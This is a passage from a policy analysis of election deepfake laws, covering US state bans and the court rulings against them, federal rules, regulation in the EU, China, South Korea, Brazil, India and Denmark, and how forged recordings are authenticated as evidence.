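More than half of US states have passed laws on election deepfakes, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen that The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. Many of these laws require campaigns, rather than platforms, to add a label. But between August 2025 and September 2026, federal judges in California, Hawaii and Montana ruled against such laws because they restrict political speech. Minnesota's ban remains in force, though judges there have rejected challenges without deciding whether it is constitutional.

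### Bans, disclaimers and duties on platforms

Some states ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates for a set period before a vote. Others allow them if they carry a disclaimer. California also tried to make large platforms take them down. These seven laws show the range:

| Law | Main rule | When it applies | Satire | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2019 | Bans deceptive deepfake videos | 30 days before an election | No separate exception | In force |
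| Minnesota, 2023 | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election | 90 days before an election in the 2023 version | No separate exception | In force |
| California AB 2839, 2024 | Bans "materially deceptive" election media | 120 days before an election, sometimes 60 days after | Allowed only with a disclaimer | Not enforceable against the people who sued |
| California AB 2655, 2024 | Makes large platforms take down deceptive election content | Around elections | – | Overridden by federal law |
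| Hawaii, 2024 | Bans deceptive media without a disclaimer | February of an election year to the general election | No exception | Permanently blocked |
| New Mexico, 2024 | Requires disclaimers on AI-generated ads and bans knowing deception | Disclaimers all year, ban for 90 days | Exempt from the ban only | Lawsuit filed in August 2026 |
| Montana, 2025 | Bans deepfakes without a disclaimer | 60 days before voting begins | Exempt | Not enforceable against the people who sued |

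The period covered by California's AB 2839, described in JURIST's *Federal court blocks California law regulating deepfakes ahead of election* (2024), included an extra 60 days. These were presumably meant to cover fakes about the counting of ballots, since the law also protected election officials and voting machines. The satirical website The Babylon Bee is challenging New Mexico's disclaimer rule, which also covers some satire, according to The Washington Times (2026). Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents the site, says in *The Babylon Bee v. Castillo* that fines could reach $20,000.

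In spring 2026, trackers counted 29 to 31 states with election deepfake laws. The total depends on the date of the count and whether it includes laws that judges have blocked, laws not yet in effect, and general impersonation laws that also cover AI. Hawaii, for example, still has a statute but cannot enforce it.

### What counts as "materially deceptive"

AB 2839 defined "materially deceptive content" as digitally made or altered audio and pictures that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Hawaii's Act 191 set four conditions, listed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The item had to be an advertisement, show someone saying or doing something they never said or did, be believable to a reasonable viewer, and come from AI or other "digital technology". An "advertisement" meant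 almost any communication that took a side on a candidate or ballot question.

Dawn O'Brien, one of the plaintiffs, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of Donald Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, Josh Green. O'Brien opposed Green and meant the joke to cost him votes. The picture arguably met all four conditions because it would identify a candidate, show an endorsement that never happened, look real and be made with AI. Act 191 also required the person sharing such an item to disregard the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes, and O'Brien openly hoped to change votes. The state's lawyer conceded that the law would cover even a private message that only one person saw.

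Penalties range from fines to prison. The maximum in Texas is a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) lets the state's campaign regulator impose a civil penalty for a first violation. A second violation can bring six months in jail, and a third can bring two years in prison. Montana allows only the candidate or the candidate's party to sue, whereas AB 2839 let anyone who received the material sue.

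### What the Texas ban leaves out

Texas makes it a crime to create a video that falsely shows a real person doing something, with intent to deceive, and to publish it within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. For the vote on 3 November 2026, that period began on 4 October. The Republican ad in which a synthetic James Talarico read out old social media posts was already running in March, long before the ban could apply to the November vote.

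Some Texans can also vote before the period begins. Federal law requires officials to send ballots to military and overseas voters 45 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant by 19 September. Montana avoids this problem by counting back from the start of voting instead of from polling day.

The Texas ban applies only to video and only in the 30 days before an election, so it would not cover a phone call with a cloned voice like the one in New Hampshire. The Russia-linked video that falsely accused Talarico appeared within that period, on 20 October, but a Texas prosecutor has little chance of bringing foreign propagandists to court.

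A longer ban would catch more forgeries but restrict more speech. Hawaii's ban would have lasted nine months in 2026. In one of the few experiments to follow participants for several days, the damage from a deepfake largely faded within a week. This suggests a short ban can cover the most dangerous days, unless rivals keep repeating an older fake.

### Why judges have ruled against the laws

The First Amendment gives political speech its strongest protection. A law that applies to speech because of its topic is content-based, and courts normally subject it to strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A law about deepfakes of candidates is content-based, as Hawaii conceded.

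A forgery does not lose this protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about holding military decorations. Six of the nine justices found the law unconstitutional, although only four of them agreed on the reasoning. Governments can still punish defamation and fraud, but these offences typically require actual harm to someone. AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and Act 191 required only a risk of harm.

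The judges in California and Hawaii accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest. California's legislators had cited the fake Biden calls. The Hawaii judge relied on research about confusion and distrust, although the record did not show whether Hawaii's legislators had considered any deepfakes that had affected elections. Both states lost because the judges thought less restrictive means were available.

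One of these was Hawaii's existing law, which prohibits people from knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when and where to vote. That rule would cover a forgery like the fake Macri video in Buenos Aires, whether a person or AI made it. Hawaii also conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted was already defamation.

Another was counterspeech, answering false speech with more speech. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) mentions fact-checking, publicly funded education about AI and X's Community Notes. In Hawaii, the state's expert agreed that better media literacy would help people recognise deepfakes, but said it would cost more than a ban. The judge replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

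Disclaimers did not make the laws constitutional, because free speech includes the right not to say what the government dictates. In the California case, Judge John Mendez found that the disclaimer required by AB 2839 would often have filled the whole screen, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for satire "would kill the joke". Montana's disclaimer requires a sponsor to state that its own ad "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". In audio, the disclaimer must last at least eight seconds, more than a quarter of a 30-second radio ad.

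Mendez also objected that AB 2839 punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not flattering ones, and he found its wording too vague. A fake in which a candidate calls for open borders might anger some voters and delight others, so its creator could not know in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the parody that had prompted the lawsuit.

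### The states' replies

California's main defence was that deepfakes defraud voters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, the state argued that the First Amendment does not protect these lies because they cause "specific tangible harms". Mendez answered that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie and suffered an injury. The state's argument is weak for an insulting video that leaves most viewers' votes unchanged, but much stronger for a forged call that gives the wrong polling date, because a person who believes it may lose their vote. Mendez suggested that California could limit its law to false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or to lies that actually interfere with it.

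Impersonation is a better analogy for many deepfakes, since the forger uses someone's identity as well as lying about them. The Montana statute's preamble compares a deepfake to a video in which a person speaks under threat. The main opinion in *Alvarez* treated long-standing laws against impersonating government officials as legitimate, but even a privacy group that supported California admitted that AB 2839 went further than those laws. A ban limited to messages falsely presented as coming from the candidate would fit the analogy better, but it would not cover most 2026 attack ads, because they name their sponsors.

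The states also argued that voters may not hear the truth in time. Hawaii's expert testified that realistic fakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for a rebuttal. The challengers' expert replied that written falsehoods are just as convincing and spread just as quickly. The experiment with Elizabeth Warren roughly supports the claim that they are just as convincing.

The judges were probably too optimistic on this point. AFP's correction could not reach everyone who had heard the Slovak recording, and Community Notes may appear too late in the last days before a vote. California's opponents also recommended Grok, X's chatbot, as a fact-checker, but most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not tell whether an image was authentic. General warnings about deepfakes, a simple form of public education, make people doubt genuine recordings too.

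However, strict scrutiny requires the state to prove that the alternatives would fail, and neither California nor Hawaii did. The states' own remedy is not clearly better, since an "AI-generated" label reduces belief in a misleading image only slightly, and the University of Washington study found no clear evidence that state laws had changed how much campaigns use AI.

### Kohls v. Bonta in California

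The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", released a video in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video a parody, but Elon Musk reposted it and Governor Gavin Newsom said such voice manipulation should be illegal. Newsom signed AB 2839 and AB 2655 on 17 September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a history of the case by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The Babylon Bee, X and others brought their own challenges.

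Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 two weeks later. On 29 August 2025 he ruled that the whole law violated the First Amendment and permanently barred California from enforcing it against the named plaintiffs. Other people do not have that protection, although they could cite his reasoning in their own lawsuits.

AB 2655, the law on platforms, failed for another reason. Mendez held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act overrides it, Legal Newsline reports. Section 230 generally protects websites from liability for what their users post and bars states from making conflicting laws. Platforms would therefore be protected even if the Supreme Court decided that political deepfakes are not protected speech.

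California appealed in September 2025 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States. The law institute's account of the plaintiffs' March 2026 brief covers only AB 2655, so the appeal may not settle the broader questions about AB 2839. If the court does address them, its ruling will also bind federal judges in Hawaii and Montana.

### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

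Kohls also sued Minnesota in September 2024, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The state submitted a declaration from a Stanford expert on misinformation, but Judge Laura Provinzino excluded it because it cited articles that ChatGPT had invented. In January 2025 she nevertheless refused to block the law. She ruled that Kohls lacked standing to sue, because a reasonable person would not take his labelled parodies for real footage, and that Franson had waited too long.

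The first of these findings is hard to reconcile with the California case, where the state said a voter might think Kohls's video of Harris was real. Mendez relied partly on evidence that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for fact. However, a few people's mistakes do not prove that a reasonable viewer would be fooled. Provinzino's approach would keep more satire outside these laws, but it leaves satirists unsure whether a prosecutor would agree that their work falls outside them.

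In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit appeals court upheld the lower court's refusal to block the law. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), Franson's 16-month delay undercut the claim of urgency. MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026) reports that the appeals judges asked only whether the lower court had abused its discretion, a much easier test for a state to pass than strict scrutiny.

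X brought a separate lawsuit. In July 2025 the court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended, but let its Section 230 claim continue (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). That December, Provinzino rejected X's request for an early ruling in its favour (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). According to FindLaw, she found that X had shown no injury and thought it unlikely that the company itself would spread deepfakes recklessly or with the aim of influencing an election.

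If a Minnesota case reaches the constitutional question, the state will face an unfavourable precedent. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that punished knowingly false statements about ballot questions, partly because opponents could answer them. Minnesota would have to show that forged voices and faces differ enough from such statements to justify a ban.

### The Hawaii and Montana rulings

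Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against Hawaii's election deepfake law, Act 191, on 30 January 2026, three days before it was due to apply to that year's elections. Park found that the law failed strict scrutiny, was too vague, and went far beyond the fraud and defamation a state may punish, covering protected speech as well. Candidates were also unlikely to sue over fakes that helped them, so in practice the law would mostly punish critics. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, calls the decision an important victory for satirical commentary.

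Montana's law is narrower than Hawaii's. It exempts satire, applies mainly to people who pay for or sponsor campaign material, and requires strong proof in civil cases. Still, it soon led to complaints about Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee, Accountability in State Government. Their mailers used AI-generated pictures to mock legislators' votes. Some showed legislators with pride flags and oversized pronoun badges, and another showed money flowing from a petrol pump.

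Bartel sued in May 2026. On 20 August, the day before a court hearing, the state's campaign regulator, Chris Gallus, declared the mailers satire and said he would dismiss all three complaints. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), Bartel's lawyers accuse the state of trying to avoid a ruling. State senator Janet Ellis, the law's main sponsor, told KTVQ in *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* that the law does not prohibit such material and only requires disclosure.

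On 16 September Judge Susan Watters found that, despite the dismissal, Bartel still had good reason to fear enforcement, given the complaints during the primary and how Gallus had handled them (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). She concluded that the law probably violates the First Amendment.

MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that the order protects only Bartel and his committee from enforcement of the law. Headlines about a blocked law therefore exaggerate its effect, since another consultant who sent out the same mailers could still face a complaint. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal judges have generally had to limit such orders to the people who sued. The order is also preliminary, so Watters could reach a different conclusion after hearing the full case.

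Even so, the Montana case suggests that exempting satire may not be enough to save a state's law. Bartel qualified for the exemption, but the regulator said so only after complaints had been pending for months and a federal lawsuit had been filed. A campaign that expects the same treatment may decide not to publish lawful satire.

### Which kinds of law have survived

Bans on political deepfakes have survived so far because nobody has challenged them successfully in court or, as in Minnesota, because the challengers waited too long or lacked standing. Prosecutors can still use the bans, and cautious campaigns will probably obey them, but their survival does not establish that they are constitutional.

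Laws that do not single out false political speech are easier to defend in court. The federal fine and the civil judgment against Steve Kramer for the fake Biden calls were based on rules about caller ID and voter intimidation, so neither required the government to decide which political messages were true. However, a jury acquitted him of the state charges.

States can also regulate sexual deepfakes more easily. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) said that a law on AI-generated intimate images is probably much easier to defend than California's rules on political speech, because the images contribute little to public debate and obviously harm the person shown. In September 2026 a judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures, which Musk's company xAI had challenged. Delay was again part of the reason. The state enacted the law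 on 7 May, but xAI did not sue until 27 July, five days before the law took effect, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

### Federal rules and bills

No federal law specifically bans political deepfakes or requires campaigns to label them. The clearest federal rule is a February 2024 Federal Communications Commission ruling that a cloned voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Automated calls to mobile phones that use a cloned voice therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent. The rule applies whether the message is true or false, which helps it avoid the objections to AB 2839. But it does not cover videos or posts, and campaigns may still make a limited number of recorded calls to home landlines without consent.

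The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined in September 2024 to write a new rule on AI. It said an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies regardless of the technology used. That ban mainly prohibits candidates and their staff from pretending to act for an opponent in a damaging way, and prohibits anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money. An ad that names its real sponsor and shows a deepfake of an opponent does not clearly violate it. The commission lost its quorum in spring 2025, and without one it cannot make rules or punish violations.

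The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became federal law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Candidates can use the law against the sexual forgeries found on deepfake sites, but the criminal ban excludes images of adults that are a "matter of public concern", a phrase that could cause disputes when the victim is a politician. The law does not cover non-sexual forgeries, such as a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe or giving a resignation speech.

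Several bills would go further. Senators from both parties reintroduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act in 2025. It would ban materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates, but it resembles the state laws that judges have rejected and would face the same constitutional objections. In 2024 Representative Shontel Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, introduced the Securing Elections From AI Deception Act, which would prohibit using AI to deprive or defraud people of their right to vote. That ban has better prospects in court because it is close to the narrower law that Mendez suggested. Brown had a bill on AI in elections pending in late 2026, but all unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

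Other politicians want to restrict what states can do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges.

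State laws aimed specifically at AI would be an obvious target for a federal override, whereas laws covering all false election media might escape it. But Park criticised Hawaii's law for that breadth, because "digital technology" could include the smallest edit to a photograph. States would avoid both problems by banning lies about when and where to vote, regardless of how the lies are made.

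## Rules in other countries and how they have been enforced

Several governments have restricted deepfakes in ways that US courts would probably strike down. South Korea bans realistic deepfakes from election campaigns in the 90 days before a vote, and India requires platforms to obey removal orders within three hours. The European Union and China rely more on marking AI content when it is made. Denmark's government wants to give people a right over their own face and voice.

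| Rule | Who must obey | Main duty | Satire and art | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies; professional users of AI | Put machine-readable marks in AI output; disclose deepfakes | Lighter disclosure | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's labelling measures | AI services, platforms and people who post | Add visible and hidden labels | No exception | Set by other laws |
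| South Korea's election act, Article 82-8 | Everyone | No realistic deepfakes in campaigning for 90 days before a vote | No exception | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won |
| Brazil's electoral court rules | Candidates, parties and platforms | No deepfakes in campaigns; labels on other AI content | No exception | Removal; loss of candidacy or seat |
| India's 2026 rules | Platforms and AI tools | Label synthetic media; remove unlawful posts within hours | No specific exception | Liability for users' posts |
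| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms | Act on notices of illegal content | Depends on national law | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Denmark's bill | Anyone who shares an imitation | Get the person's consent | Exempt, unless it is seriously harmful misinformation | Damages |

### Marking duties in the EU and China

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. It also requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to tell the audience when they publish a deepfake. This second duty covers a party that makes a realistic video of an opponent, but not a voter who makes one as a private joke. Evidently satirical or artistic works also need a disclosure, in a form that does not spoil the work, which partly answers the objection that a compulsory notice ruins the joke.

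The rule on text is weaker. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a label, but Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, says text is exempt if a human has reviewed it before publication. A European newspaper that edited one of the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" columns and took responsibility for it would probably not have had to label it.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force six days earlier, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the disclosure duties on schedule, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Omnibus gave generative AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. ComplianceHub explains that newer systems had no such grace period. The marking duty has applied to all generative AI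 systems for only a few days, so there is no enforcement record to judge.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that sets out practical steps for complying with the law. One part covers marking and detection by AI companies, and the other covers labels on deepfakes and text. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the code has been formally found adequate. A company that doesn't follow the code must still meet the law's requirements and show regulators how it does so by other means.

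China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further by also requiring platforms to look for unmarked material. AI services must add both what the legal blog Inside Privacy calls an explicit label, which people can see or hear, and an implicit one, which is data hidden in the file. Platforms then check each upload. They label it as AI-generated if they find the hidden data, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared the use of AI, and as suspected AI-generated content if they only detect signs of AI. These three levels convey uncertainty more accurately than a single label would. But the third depends on detectors, which could wrongly flag genuine footage of an official's misconduct as suspected AI-generated content.

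Chinese companies complied quickly and visibly. Caixin Global (2025) lists DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the video app Douyin among those that added watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. Text copied from Zhipu's chatbot includes a disclaimer. Such reports show that large companies changed their products, but not what share of synthetic posts now has a label. China also has no competitive national elections, so its experience is weak evidence of whether labels help voters.

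### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea's parliament added Article 82-8 to the election law in December 2023. The article bans making, editing or sharing AI-generated sound, pictures or video for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote if they are hard to distinguish from reality. The ban applies even if the material is labelled or the person shown has consented. The avatar "AI Yoon", which Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign used openly to answer voters' questions in 2022, would now be illegal in that period. Before the 90 days begin, campaigners may use deepfakes if they label them.

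The number of deepfakes that officials act on has risen steeply:

| Election | Deepfake posts |
|---|---|
| National Assembly, April 2024 | 387 detected |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 deletion requests |
| Local, June 2026 (to late May) | More than 10,300 deletion requests |

The first figure comes from Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*, and the other two from Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. Some of the 27-fold increase between 2024 and 2025 may reflect more intensive searching. For 2026 the commission had a team of 440 people working on false information and defamation, plus a government-developed detector called Aegis, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*. An election official said in the same article that staff increasingly depend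 on the program because they can't recognise many fakes by eye. False positives matter more here than in a newsroom because they could lead to a deletion request or a criminal complaint. The official also acknowledged that the commission struggles to see what people share in closed group chats.

Far fewer cases have led to convictions than to deletion requests. The commission filed its first criminal complaint over deepfakes in the 2025 presidential race, days before the vote (OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025)). That December, a local branch issued the first fines, charging two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes this as the first enforcement of the law, which is true only if a criminal complaint does not count as enforcement. The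 fines came more than five months before the next election, so they were presumably for missing labels rather than for breaching the ban. In February 2026, a candidate was reported to police over a deepfake containing false information, again before the 90-day period had begun (OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026)). By late May, police had also apprehended 921 people for false propaganda of all kinds, not only deepfakes.

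Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports figures on platforms' compliance that an opposition member of parliament obtained from the commission. Of 251,379 illegal election posts detected in four elections since 2022, again of all kinds, 11,105 were still online despite requests to delete them. If the commission asked for all of the posts to be deleted, more than 95% had gone, though the article presents the figures as a serious failure. The slow replies from Facebook, Instagram and YouTube are a better reason for concern, because deleting a post after polling day is too late to prevent any harm to the election.

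### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the rules for campaign material and judges violations. Santano (2025) explains in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* that the court regulated AI for the 2024 municipal elections because no federal law covered it.

The 2024 rules require a notice on AI-generated campaign material and ban deepfakes, even flattering ones that the candidate has authorised. A candidate who uses one can lose the candidacy or, after winning, the seat, which deters someone who wants to hold office much more than a fine would. Platforms share liability if they fail to remove prohibited material promptly during the campaign.

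For the general election of October 2026, the court added stricter rules around the vote. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, campaigns could not post new AI-made or AI-altered content showing a candidate or public figure. The ban included reposts and paid promotion (O Popular, 2026). The same window would have covered the Slovak recording, the fake Biden calls and the Buenos Aires video. But the rules bind candidates and parties, so they could at most have discouraged politicians from sharing the Slovak recording, whose maker is unknown.

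In a 2026 case, the Partido Liberal, former president Jair Bolsonaro's party, complained about a video that Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy from the rival Workers' Party, had posted before the official campaign began. The video appeared to use AI and had no clear notice saying so. A judge ordered its removal, and the full court upheld the order (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000*). A missing notice is easier to establish than deception, which helps a court act in days but also lets rivals seek the removal of videos that deceived nobody.

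Brazilian specialists have mixed views of the rules. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a technical note by Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) from ARTIGO 19 and other civil society groups, finds both important advances and problems in the 2026 changes. Coura, Liz and Gomes, in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, had already criticised the distinction between deepfakes, which are banned, and other AI-generated content, which needs only a notice. The distinction made some sense when a deepfake meant an altered recording, but generators can now produce the same result without any original footage, so two nearly identical videos may fall under different rules. However, the court revises its rules for every election to take account of experience (Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026)), which a legislature would find hard to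 do.

### Removal within hours in India and on notice in the EU

India's government amended its rules for internet companies in February 2026. Platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a court order or a notice from an authorised official. When a person complains of being impersonated, including in a morphed image, the limit is two hours. Large platforms also have to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label synthetic content. A platform that fails in these duties risks losing its legal protection from liability for what its users post. The rules exempt routine editing and good-faith educational material but contain no specific exception for satire.

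A three-hour limit would have made a difference in Slovakia, but AFP's fact-checkers needed twice that long to reach a verdict. An official who has to decide faster, and the platform that receives the order, will know less than the fact-checkers did.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can notify a platform of illegal content. The platform has to decide promptly and carefully, though the act sets no fixed number of hours, and it has to give the uploader its reasons and offer an appeal. Other EU and national laws define what is illegal, so a misleading deepfake that breaks none of them can stay up.

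Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok under this duty after Romania annulled an election. The duty can cover coordinated accounts and hidden promotion as well as deepfakes.

### Denmark's right over a face and a voice

A Danish bill would make many deepfakes illegal, which would bring them under the EU's removal system. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced it on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

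The details are clearest in an earlier version that Denmark submitted to the European Commission, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. It prohibits sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance, voice or movements without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. An imitation is realistic if people might confuse it with the real person. Giving the person discreet elven ears would not necessarily exempt a video from the ban, but neon green skin and pink eyes would. A clear statement that the video is synthetic would usually exempt it too.

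Danish criminal law already punishes improper manipulation of someone's appearance with up to six months in prison, and defamation with a longer maximum sentence. The draft adds no criminal penalty, but victims would only have to prove that the imitation is realistic and unauthorised, not that it was improper or made with bad intent. They could then send the platform a notice. Denmark's culture ministry points out that a platform that ignores such notices can be fined under the Digital Services Act. The removal would apply only in Denmark, so people in other countries could still see the clip.

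The Commission asked Denmark to revise the draft. Preiss (2026), in *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law*, reports that the Commission thought the draft could expand platforms' liability beyond EU rules and conflict with the AI Act. The Commission also doubted that intellectual property law was the right tool. That doubt seems reasonable, because copyright mainly protects works that people can sell, whereas a politician in a forged video wants protection from being misrepresented.

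### Can officials turn removal powers on critics?

Satire is the hardest part of the Danish proposal. The draft exempts caricature, parody and criticism of those in power unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously harm other people's rights or interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar exception in the October bill. The think tank Justitia objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*, a parliamentary question, raised the same point and asked whether the government had documented any case in which a deepfake had threatened Danish democracy.

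Stampe told B.T. that the courts would have to draw the line and that this would be difficult. She said someone had turned a photograph of her into a talking video, which she found deeply intrusive, even if it ended with a notice that it was satire. Her reaction is understandable, but it shows why politicians should not decide such cases.

South Korea's practice is more worrying. Before one presidential election, its election commission and an industry body told internet companies that a deepfake with even the slightest chance of misleading voters broke the law (Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*). *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election* (Choi, 2025) reports that some of the videos circulating in 2025 were meant to ridicule leading candidates. The deletion totals don't separate such mockery from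 forged evidence of wrongdoing, so we can't tell from them how much legitimate criticism was removed.

India's government planned a fact-checking unit that could mark posts about the government's work as false. Platforms that kept those posts up could have been held legally liable. The comedian Kunal Kamra challenged the plan, and the Bombay High Court struck it down in September 2024, partly because terms such as "fake" and "misleading" were too vague. Since November 2025, only senior officials may issue removal notices, and they must give reasons. These safeguards make abuse easier to trace, but the officials still work for governments that the posts may criticise.

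Even an honest official can cause too much removal, because the penalties push platforms toward deletion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving an unlawful post online costs a platform 50 times as much as wrongly deleting a lawful one. If *p* is the chance that a post is unlawful, leaving it up has an expected cost of 50*p*, and deleting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Deletion is cheaper whenever *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. If appeals made a wrongful deletion ten times as costly, the threshold would rise to about 17%. The right to appeal in the EU's law therefore matters even to people who never use it, because it gives platforms a reason to delete fewer lawful posts. A short deadline weakens this protection, since winning an appeal a week after the vote does a satirist little good.

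### Do marking duties burden only the honest?

Critics of general marking usually complain that lawful users comply while forgers use software that leaves no mark. They are largely right about forgers, and a European fine will do little to deter a foreign propagandist who runs a downloadable model.

Regulators reply that deliberate forgery is only part of the problem. The law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) explains that the code also addresses the risk that synthetic content will erode trust in public information. Marks can also alert people who would otherwise share a synthetic picture without knowing its origin. China tries to address deliberate forgery as well by banning tampering with labels and requiring platforms to look for unmarked content.

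The burden that labelling rules place on honest users depends on how the rules are designed. India first proposed labels covering at least a tenth of an image, then dropped the size requirement after objections. The EU exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. China lets a user obtain a file without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months, and a dissident might reasonably fear that record more than the label.

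A hidden mark that the AI company adds automatically seems worth the small burden. The case for compulsory visible labels on all AI content is weaker, because they had only a modest benefit in experiments and they make people doubt honest material.

### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU

Another EU law, the regulation on political advertising, had a much larger effect on lawful campaigning. Since 10 October 2025, it has required every political ad to show who paid for it, how much they paid and whether it was aimed at particular groups. Advertisers generally need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads in the three months before a vote. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover. Google and Meta called the requirements unworkable or legally uncertain and stopped selling political ads in the EU.

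European parties therefore cannot buy the kind of AI-generated attack ads on Facebook or YouTube that American campaigns bought in 2026, but ordinary posts are unaffected. During the Dutch campaign of October 2025, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's far-right party turned out to be running a Facebook page that posted AI-generated images discrediting Frans Timmermans, the leader of the main left-wing alliance. Wilders apologised. A paid ad would have had to name its sponsor, but the page's followers were not told who ran it.

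## Forged evidence in court

A party who offers a recording in a US federal trial has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for this. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine. If so, the jury normally hears it, listens to the other side's objections and decides whether it is genuine. Most states have similar rules.

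### How a cloned voicemail could pass the test

Suppose Ann plays a voicemail in which her former business partner, Ben, seems to threaten her. Ben says the message is a voice clone. Ann's brother, who has known Ben for ten years, testifies that the voice is Ben's. His testimony is normally enough to authenticate the message under Rule 901. Even a judge who thought there was only a 30% chance that the message was genuine would still admit it, as long as a reasonable jury could believe the brother.

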